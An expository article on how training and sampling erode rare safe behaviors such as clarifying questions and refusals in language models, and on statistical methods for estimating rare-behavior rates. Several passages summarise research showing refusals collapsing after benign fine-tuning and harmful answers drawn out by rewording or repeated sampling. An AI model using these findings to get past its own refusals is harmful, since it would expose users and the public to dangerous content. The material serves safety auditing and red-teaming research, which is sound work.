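# Rare Safe Behaviors in Language Models: How Training and Sampling Preserve or Remove Them

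## Policies, rare behaviors and the steps that change them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, a sampler draws one of them at random, and the two steps repeat until the response is complete, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Some responses are safer than others. A model may refuse to help with a crime, abstain from a question that has no answer or lies beyond its knowledge, hedge by stating how uncertain its answer is, or ask what the user meant by an ambiguous request. Developers want all of these behaviors, but models often show them only occasionally on the prompts that call for them, and further training can make them even rarer.

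### Responses, behaviors and their probabilities

In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, the rule for choosing the next action is the *policy*. For language models, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines the policy as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt. No computer could list that distribution, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. The model supplies it one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens:

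$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness comes from these token choices, since adding a chosen token to the text is deterministic.

Any one wording of a clarifying question has a tiny probability, even in a model that asks often, because there are so many ways to ask. The useful unit is therefore the *behavior*, a set $S$ of responses whose probabilities add up:

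$$\pi(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y \mid x)$$

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that search for rare responses, defines behaviors this way. The *behavior rate* is this probability on a stated set of prompts with a stated sampler.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives "Who played Annie?" as an example of an ambiguous question, because the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses. Suppose a policy names one actress outright in 90% of its responses, names one but hedges in 8%, and asks which film the user means in 2%. The hedges and clarifying questions lie in the *tail*, the low-probability part of the policy's distribution on that prompt.

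These illustrative figures are plausible. Su and Cardie gave 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 generations. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models labeled a majority of the ambiguous ones correctly, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. The models had some ability to detect ambiguity but seldom showed it in their answers.

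Those models are now old, and the picture for newer ones is more mixed. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) reports that, when prompted to decide whether to clarify, GPT-5.6 Sol asks clarifying questions too often and GPT-4o too rarely. However, a prompt that mentions the option of asking makes the test easier than a bare request, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behavior as scarce in practice. A rate of 2% is plausible for a model without special training in asking, but it is not an estimate for the best current models.

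### Rare in the policy, rare in the traffic

The clarifying question is rare in the policy, meaning that the model usually does something else even when a prompt calls for one. Other behaviors are rare only in the traffic, because few prompts call for them, but the model shows them reliably when a prompt does.

Responses to suicidal users are an example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time. So the behavior rate is high on the relevant prompts, but those prompts are rare.

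Training can remove the two kinds of rare behavior in different ways. Reinforcement learning updates a policy using responses that the policy itself produces. If an update uses eight responses to "Who played Annie?" and each has a 2% chance of asking a question, the chance that none of them asks one is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. In that case, a reward for asking has no response to reinforce. A behavior that is rare in the traffic is at risk when training lacks the prompts that call for it. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five with signs of suicidal thoughts, and drawing more responses to the other 9,995 would not protect the behavior.

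Fine-tuning can quickly remove a near-certain behavior. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral 7B model on pairs of safer and less safe responses until only 0.06% of its responses to a set of harmful requests were harmful. After they fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the harmful rate rose to 75.4%. They attribute much of this fragility to stock refusals, short formulas with little connection to the request, so they built training pairs that favor more natural safe responses. With those pairs, the rate after fine-tuning was still 71.3%, so wording may matter but accounts for little of the loss in this setting.

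### What a 2% rate is worth

At a rate of 2%, 98 out of 100 people who send ambiguous requests get no clarifying question, which is poor service. That rate is more useful to whoever trains the next version, because they can collect examples of the behavior by sampling. Plain sampling takes $1/\pi(S \mid x)$ responses per example on average, which is 50 at a rate of 2% and 5,000 at 0.02%. A behavior can therefore become impractical to find, and so to reward, well before its probability reaches zero. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts so that a behavior with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear about 500 times. They kept this feasible by using a very small model and capping responses at 50 tokens.

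None of this makes the tail good in itself. It also holds rare harmful responses, and ordinary safety training puts many of them there: as Dorman and colleagues note, undesirable outputs are often frequent in a freshly trained model, and later training makes them improbable without eliminating them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests for dangerous information had a small but nonzero chance of success, even where most responses were refusals. Small chances compound. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ of drawing a harmful response, the probability of at least one such response among $n$ requests is

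$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If $p_i$ is one in 10,000, then 100,000 requests will almost certainly produce at least one harmful response, and the expected number is ten. A change that makes every improbable response more likely would increase these harmful responses along with the clarifying questions. An auditor has to track named behaviors separately, since "more diversity" could mean more of either.

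### Entropy and the two divergences

*Entropy* measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is 0.375 for the three behaviors in the example, using natural logarithms, and falls to 0.279 if the 2% moves to direct answers. Entropy over whole responses is much larger because it also includes variation in wording, so it can stay high even if clarifying questions disappear entirely.

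To compare a policy $\pi$ with a target distribution $p$, such as a teacher model or a set of examples, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions match. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so it penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to things the target does. It is often called *mass-covering*. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples and penalizes it for doing things the target rarely does, so it is called *mode-seeking*.

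Suppose the target is the 90/8/2 distribution and the policy answers 91.99% of the time, hedges 8% and asks a question 0.01%. Forward KL is 0.086 and reverse KL is 0.020. If the policy stops asking altogether and answers 92% of the time, forward KL becomes infinite, but reverse KL stays at about 0.020, so the reverse KL penalty for dropping the question entirely is small.

That isn't a reason to prefer forward KL everywhere. Replace the question with a harmful response that the target gives 0.01% of the time and the policy 2%, and the numbers swap: reverse KL is now 0.086 and forward KL 0.020. Reverse KL is the stricter of the two about bad responses that the policy has added. (Infinite values are also awkward in practice. Xun and colleagues cap what any single response can contribute to forward KL, so that one missed response doesn't decide the score.)

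### From pretraining to distillation

*Pretraining* fits the model to a huge body of text by raising the probability of each next token. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) shows that this amounts to minimizing forward KL from the data to the model. Pretraining sets the starting rate for clarifying questions, which reflects how often writers of similar text asked them.

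*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same objective to chosen pairs of prompt and response. Lambert says the early recipe used about 10,000 examples and Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million. SFT pushes the 2% rate toward zero if those examples always answer ambiguous requests outright, but it can raise the rate if they include clarifying questions.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of responses. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains to score well on it. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

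$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is a reverse KL, and $\beta$ sets its strength. RLHF raises the 2% if the reward model scores questions above answers and lowers it if answers score higher, and the penalty limits the change in either case. Su and Cardie suspect that answers usually score higher, because annotators reward responses that look useful, but they didn't test this. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

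*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. A clarifying question contains no final answer, so unless the designers reward it separately, it scores as a failure and its probability falls below 2%.

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response while other acceptable kinds lose probability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that scores for individual responses don't reveal this loss, because each remaining response can be excellent. The cause is in dispute. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself, which is to maximize average reward. Huang and colleagues identify sampling noise as another cause. They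 prove that when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, even with no reward differences, its expected entropy falls, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update.

Training data also matter, perhaps more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning at each training stage of the open Olmo 3 models, over 15 tasks. The losses below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

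| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think line learned its reasoning from only two teacher models and lost most of its diversity at SFT. The Instruct line, trained on broader data, lost more at DPO. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its diversity, which is evidence against blaming the loss on reward maximization alone. But these scores are averages of general output diversity, and on tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop came from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure clarifying questions or refusals, and a model could lose either without much change in these scores.

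*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the older form, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, which is forward KL again. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on it, which Huang and colleagues classify as reverse KL. Distillation can restore the 2% if the teacher asks questions, though a student that rarely asks gives an on-policy teacher few questions to score. This step has become more important. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train several specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merge their skills by on-policy distillation. Real recipes also repeat and reorder the stages, so a behavior's rate may rise and fall several times before release.

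### Sampling at deployment

After training, the operator still chooses how to draw tokens, and that choice can raise or cut the 2% without touching the model's weights. The model gives each token $v$ a raw score, or logit, $z_v$. *Temperature* $T$ divides the logits before they become probabilities:

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature $T = 1$ have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token. Typical default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

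*Truncation* removes improbable tokens before the sampler draws one. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps more tokens when probability is spread more evenly. Min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with that fraction set to 0.1, where the cutoff is 0.08 if the top token has probability 0.8 and 0.005 if it has probability 0.05. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. La Rosa notes that top-p and min-p can keep different tokens depending on whether the sampler applies temperature before or after truncation, because temperature changes the probabilities they depend on. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature doesn't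 change their ranking.

These rules act on one token at a time, regardless of the behavior it begins. A clarifying question and a direct answer may differ from the first token, such as "Which" versus an actress's name. The temperature formula gives every token some probability, however small, so training by itself can make the question extremely unlikely but not impossible. Truncation can make it impossible if the cutoff removes every token that could begin a question.

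## Measuring how often the behavior occurs

The rate of a behavior depends on the prompts and the sampler, so an auditor has to fix both before counting. Small samples and labeling mistakes can easily hide a behavior that occurs 2% of the time, or suggest one that never occurs.

### Choosing prompts and drawing samples

Measuring how often a behavior occurs starts with a written definition of it. "Asks a clarifying question" is ambiguous if a response names the actress in the 1982 film and then adds "or did you mean the 2014 film?" Counting that response as a question, a hedge or an answer can change both the measured rates and the comparisons between models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that scored 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts under several definitions of failure. The ratios between the models' failure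 rates changed with the definition, because the broader definitions also counted gibberish or any response that wasn't a refusal.

Prompts should come in matched pairs, with the behavior appropriate for one prompt but not for the other. For example, "Who played Annie?" calls for a clarifying question, but "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" does not. A policy that asks for clarification 2% of the time on both prompts is not responding to ambiguity. For refusals, harmful requests should be paired with harmless ones that resemble them, to detect over-refusal.

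The set also needs many wordings of each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

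The auditor then draws many responses to each prompt at temperature one without truncation, so that they come from the model's unmodified distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it misses rare responses. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them in 10,000 draws at temperature one. A single random draw is little better than greedy decoding, because whether the model refuses can change with the seed or the temperature.

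Repeating the measurement with the deployment sampler shows how often users see the behavior. If the behavior occurs in 2% of samples from the policy but never in the deployed product, the weights still hold it and the sampler is removing it. The auditor runs both measurements at every saved checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights at one point in training), using the same prompts and the same definition of the behavior.

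### How many samples are enough

If none of 300 responses contains a clarifying question, the rate could still be nearly 1%. A behavior with a rate of 1% has a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of never appearing in 300 responses, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If a behavior never appears in $n$ responses, this limit is approximately $3/n$, or 0.1% for 3,000 responses.

Six questions in 300 responses give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. That is too wide to detect a halving. To tell a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$, each checkpoint needs about

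$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

samples. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 2% against 1%, the formula gives roughly 2,300 samples per checkpoint. A larger drop, from 2% to 0.5%, takes only about 860, but 0.2% against 0.1% takes about 23,500.

The number of prompts those samples cover also matters. With 23 prompts and 100 draws each, the formula applies only to the average rate on those 23 prompts, not to the rate on other ambiguous requests. If a few prompts account for most of the questions, 460 prompts with five draws each will give a better estimate of the rate on new prompts.

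When a behavior should occur every time, such as refusing to help with a serious crime, the rare event to count is a failure. Failures can be concentrated in a small set of similar prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studied templated math problems, not safe behavior, and found that wrong answers clustered at a few values of some of the numbers in the problems. A random sample of prompts could easily miss such a cluster.

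### When the judge makes mistakes

Reading 2,300 responses per checkpoint is tedious, so another language model, the *judge*, usually labels them. Suppose the true rate of clarifying questions is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) but wrongly flags 1% of the other responses. Out of 100,000 responses, 500 are clarifying questions, and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags 995 of the other 99,500. About 69% of its 1,445 flags are therefore wrong, and the flagged rate of 1.4% is nearly three times the true rate.

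If the auditor knows the error rates, the average can be corrected. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the flagged rate $p$ and the true rate $\theta$, where $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the *specificity*, the share of other responses that the judge correctly leaves unflagged:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

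With the numbers above, $\theta = (0.01445 + 0.99 - 1)/0.89 = 0.005$, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the hand-labeled examples used to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$.

This correction is unreliable at low rates. Suppose people label 1,000 responses that are not clarifying questions and find that the judge wrongly flags ten. The false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, which would put the corrected rate between about 1.1% and less than zero, so a thousand labels are too few to show that the behavior occurs at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero.

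In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge evaluating customer-transaction agents caught only about 20% of defects. On one dataset it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true defect rate from zero flags.

At a 2% rate, it is often simpler to have people check every flagged response. The judge described above would flag about 64 of 2,300 responses, about 41 of them correctly. Checking these removes the false positives but doesn't recover the misses, so the auditor still has to measure sensitivity on a separate set of known clarifying questions. Reusing one set of error rates for every checkpoint also assumes that those rates don't change between checkpoints. If a later checkpoint phrases its questions less directly, the judge may miss more of them, and the flagged rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

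### Rates too low to count

For very low rates, the method that takes the least compute is to write out a response, such as "Which film do you mean?", and compute its log-probability in a single pass, without sampling. Jones and colleagues did this with sentences that reveal how to make dangerous substances, and point out that the method misses the same instructions in a different word order. A behavior's rate is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that show it, so adding up the probabilities of a list of distinct complete responses gives a lower bound on the rate, usually a very loose one. Changes in log-probability are more informative than levels. If the log-probability falls from −12 to −20 between checkpoints, that wording has become about 3,000 times rarer.

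*Importance sampling* covers more wordings. It draws responses from a different model $q$, the *proposal*, which shows the behavior often, and then weights each one by how much less likely it is under the policy $\pi$:

$$\hat{\pi}(S \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in S], \qquad y_i \sim q$$

A clarifying question with probability $10^{-10}$ under the policy and $10^{-8}$ under the proposal counts as 0.01 of a case. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every relevant response. In practice it may almost never produce some of them, a problem that Yang, Mittal and colleagues call under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Suppose the proposal's clarifying question is nearly always "Which film?", while the policy's is more likely to be "Do you mean 1982, 1999 or 2014?" Most estimates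 will then be far too low. Occasionally the second wording will appear in the sample, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined *low probability estimation* as estimating how often inputs from a known distribution produce a given output when random sampling would find no cases. They used transformers of one, two and four layers with greedy decoding, so all the randomness lay in the inputs. The targets were single tokens with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, which they measured using about four billion random inputs per model and distribution. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling over inputs did best. Activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or logits and estimates the probability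 from its tail, came second but beat plain sampling. They remained interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same setup in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method estimates the probability of a rare event by setting a series of easier thresholds in activation space and multiplying the probabilities of passing from each to the next. It often outperformed the best earlier activation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

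Most other work from 2026 fixes the prompt and looks for rare responses, as in the clarifying-question example. Angell and colleagues build a proposal by *steering*, adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. Yang and colleagues build theirs by training a change to the model's weights. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the model's logits with those of a less safe variant. They measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, then extend the trend to the original model.

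Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only two checkpoints. If $M$ is the earlier one and $N$ the later, they sample each token $u$ from

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\right] - \log Z_\alpha$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the later checkpoint and $\alpha = 0$ the earlier one, while positive values exaggerate whatever training removed. An unlabeled scan finds a value of $\alpha$ at which failures should be common. A judge then labels about 1,000 responses drawn there, and the token probabilities of the failures show how fast the log of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. A straight line leads back to both checkpoints.

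*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare behavior occurs without a proposal. The method generates many responses in parallel, periodically groups them by how promising they look, and copies or drops some so that each group has about the same number. The responses left in each group share its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor. The same samples can be reused if the definition of the behavior changes. The method probably works better for behavior that builds up over a response than for a response that opens with a question, because the first token still comes from ordinary sampling.

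| Source | What the method needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights; safe and unsafe examples | Harmful, sycophantic and hallucinated responses | Matched direct sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights; a score to guide training | Over 300 artificial events, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 | Over 800 times as efficient, on average, for specified tokens at $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
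| Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of a less safe variant | Compliance with harmful requests, on Qwen 3 4B | Equally good at picking out prompts that ever fail, with up to 30 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of two checkpoints | Insecure code, on Qwen3-8B | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

None of these tests involved clarifying questions, and the hallucination test is the closest to a test of abstention. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues looks the most useful for following a behavior through training, because a developer already has the checkpoints. Their results also show that under-coverage can make an estimate far too low. On one coding task, none of the failing programs from direct sampling appeared among the amplified ones. The importance sampling estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3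 times the true rate. The straight line was less accurate in other cases, including one estimate that was five times too high and another that was eight times too low.

An outside auditor may have only API access to a model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for such auditors to estimate how often prompts from a stated distribution lead to severe responses. The estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both methods were feasible, but their accuracy at much lower probabilities is unknown.

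### Forecasting from the most extreme prompts

Deployment will bring many more prompts than the test did, some of them worse than any tested, so a good estimate for each test prompt is not enough. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompts will be. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They computed each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that it draws out the harmful behavior, mostly using the fixed sentences described above.

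The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It converts each probability to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assumes that, among the highest scores, the log of the fraction of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores mark the top 1% to the top 0.1%. A line through those ten points, extended to one in 100,000, predicts the score of the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

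Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. A minority of large misses must account for much of that 1.7 average, because 72% of the forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. When the researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would match the harmful sentence, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller test, they sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were larger.

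Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that fitting a line to the few highest scores tends to overpredict the maximum. The forecast can still be too low if deployment contains a rare group of high-risk prompts that the test set missed.

Overprediction is the safer error when measuring harm, but it is dangerous when measuring a desired behavior because it makes the behavior look more common than it is. The highest rate across prompts also matters much less, since one prompt in 100,000 that reliably draws a clarifying question does nothing for the people who sent the others. An auditor of desired behavior should look at the average rate and at the prompts where the rate is lowest. The upper tail is useful only for finding prompts that yield training examples. The loss function that Parulekar and Liu propose for comparing estimators can be set to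 penalize overestimates more than underestimates, which would suit audits of desired behavior. When the desired behavior should be nearly certain, the forecasts apply unchanged to its failures.

### Suppressed or erased

If a behavior never appears in the sampled responses, the model may have lost the underlying ability or only stopped using it. The difference affects the remedy, since a suppressed behavior should be easier to restore. The distinction is a matter of degree, because every response has some probability before truncation. A workable definition is that a behavior is *suppressed* if the model can still identify when it is appropriate and produce it with little help, and *erased* if the model has to learn it again.

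As a first check, the auditor can compare the log-probabilities of several clarifying questions after ambiguous prompts and after clear versions of those prompts. If "Which film do you mean?" is a thousand times more likely after "Who played Annie?" than after the version that names the film, the model still responds to the ambiguity, even if the question rarely appears in samples. If the two probabilities are equal, the model may have lost that sensitivity, or it may now use a wording that the auditor didn't try.

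Su and Cardie found that models that seldom asked for clarification could often label a question as ambiguous. A prompt that invites the behavior, such as "If a question has several meanings, ask which one I intend," tests more of the ability. If the model then asks about ambiguous questions and answers clear ones, it can still both recognize ambiguity and ask about it. But because the prompt tells the model to ask, success doesn't show that it would ever do so without the instruction. Failure is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability, because another wording might work.

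Briefly fine-tuning a model on a few dozen examples can bring out behavior that no prompt does. But the fine-tuning might also teach a capable model to ask clarifying questions even if it had never done so before. The test therefore needs a control, such as a checkpoint from before the model learned to ask, trained on the same examples. If the later checkpoint recovers the behavior faster, including on kinds of ambiguity that the examples leave out, then some of the behavior probably survived. Jones and colleagues warn that searching for a behavior by optimizing prompts or fine-tuning can turn up behavior too rare to matter in practice, and can also miss behavior that is there.

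The amplification method used by Reichherzer and colleagues cannot show whether the later checkpoint is still able to ask clarifying questions. It may make these questions common again, but it samples from a combination of both checkpoints, so the ability could come entirely from the earlier one.

### Finding the step that lost the behavior

Comparing checkpoints shows when the behavior disappeared. The figures below are invented for illustration. They represent 2,300 responses per checkpoint to ordinary ambiguous prompts, and a separate test with a prompt that invites questions.

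| Checkpoint | Questions counted | Rate (95% interval) | Rate when invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 46 | 2.0% (1.5–2.7%) | 70% |
| After DPO | 41 | 1.8% (1.3–2.4%) | 72% |
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 23 | 1.0% (0.6–1.5%) | 71% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.1% (0.0–0.3%) | 69% |

The small drop after DPO could easily be due to chance. The loss came during reinforcement learning, and the steady rate in the last column suggests that the behavior was suppressed.

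Comparing each of ten checkpoints with the next takes nine tests. At 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, so the auditor needs to confirm any apparent drop with fresh samples. If the rate fell once and stayed low, the auditor can find the drop with fewer tests by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. Six such tests narrow 64 intervals to one. This search can go wrong if the rate rose and fell several times, which the auditor can check with little compute by scoring a fixed list of clarifying questions at every checkpoint.

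The earlier checkpoint can also serve as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. Suppose 46 of its 2,300 responses are clarifying questions, and the later checkpoint is on average 1% as likely to produce those questions. The later checkpoint's estimated rate is then about 0.02%, which is too low to measure by counting cases in another 2,300 responses. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out any new ways of asking that the later checkpoint has learned.

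A training stage combines data, rewards and a penalty, so knowing the step doesn't identify the cause. In reinforcement learning, a behavior's rate depends partly on whether it earns more reward than the alternatives, so it helps to record the average rewards for questions and direct answers alongside the rate. Rerunning the stage from the last good checkpoint with one ingredient changed provides stronger evidence. If clarifying questions survive when the reward is changed to stop scoring them as failures, and disappear again when the old reward is restored, the reward was responsible.

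## Copying the behavior from examples or from a teacher model

When an audit finds that clarifying questions have become too rare, the most direct remedy is to train the model on more of them. The model can imitate written examples, or it can learn to match the probabilities of a teacher model. Either way, it learns how often the behavior occurs as well as what it looks like, and careless data preparation can set that rate to zero. Nearly all the experiments on copying safe behavior measured refusal, so applying their results to clarifying questions and hedges is partly inference.

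### What fine-tuning copies

Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, minimizes forward KL from the data to the model. If the data's responses to a prompt $x$ follow a distribution $p$, the average loss has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which moves the model's probabilities toward the data's. Suppose 2% of the responses to ambiguous prompts in the training data are clarifying questions, and the model asks one with probability $q$. The part of the loss that depends on $q$ is $-0.02\log q - 0.98\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.02$.

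If the data contain no questions, the loss becomes $-\log(1-q)$, which keeps falling until $q$ reaches zero. Forward KL is mass-covering in the sense that it penalizes the model for giving too little probability to behavior in the data. It doesn't penalize the model for losing a behavior it used to have if the data leave that behavior out.

The drop may be slow. In a toy model where a single logit decides between asking and answering, the gradient on that logit equals $q$, the probability of asking, so it shrinks as questions become rarer. The number of steps is proportional to the increase in $1/q$, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes 18 times as many steps as going from 2% to 1%. If the model rarely asks questions to begin with, a short fine-tuning run on direct answers could therefore leave much of that rate intact. Real models share parameters across prompts, though, so training on one kind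 of prompt also changes behavior on others. That is how the Mistral model tested by Zhang and colleagues could lose near-certain refusals after training on ordinary instructions.

Since fine-tuning copies the rate in the data, a developer can choose that rate. But which prompts show the behavior matters as much as how many do. If a developer randomly picks 300 of 1,000 ambiguous prompts to get a clarifying question, the model can at best learn to ask 30% of the time on all of them. If the developer instead picks the 300 where a wrong guess would harm the user most, the model can learn to ask in cases like those.

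### How rare responses drop out of the data

Many training sets consist of responses sampled from another model, called the teacher. If the teacher asks a clarifying question 2% of the time and the developer samples four responses per prompt, there is a 92% chance ($0.98^4$) that none of the four responses to a given prompt contains one. Out of 1,000 ambiguous prompts, about 78 would have at least one response with a question. The set would still contain about 80 questions in 4,000 responses, so a model that generalizes well could learn to ask about 2% of the time. But it would learn little about which prompts the teacher is most likely to ask about. The developer would need 149 samples per prompt for a 95% chance of getting at least one question.

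Small training sets can miss the behavior. With 100 ambiguous prompts and one response to each, there is a 13% chance that no response contains a clarifying question. Sampling the teacher at a low temperature increases this risk because it makes rare responses rarer in the student's training data.

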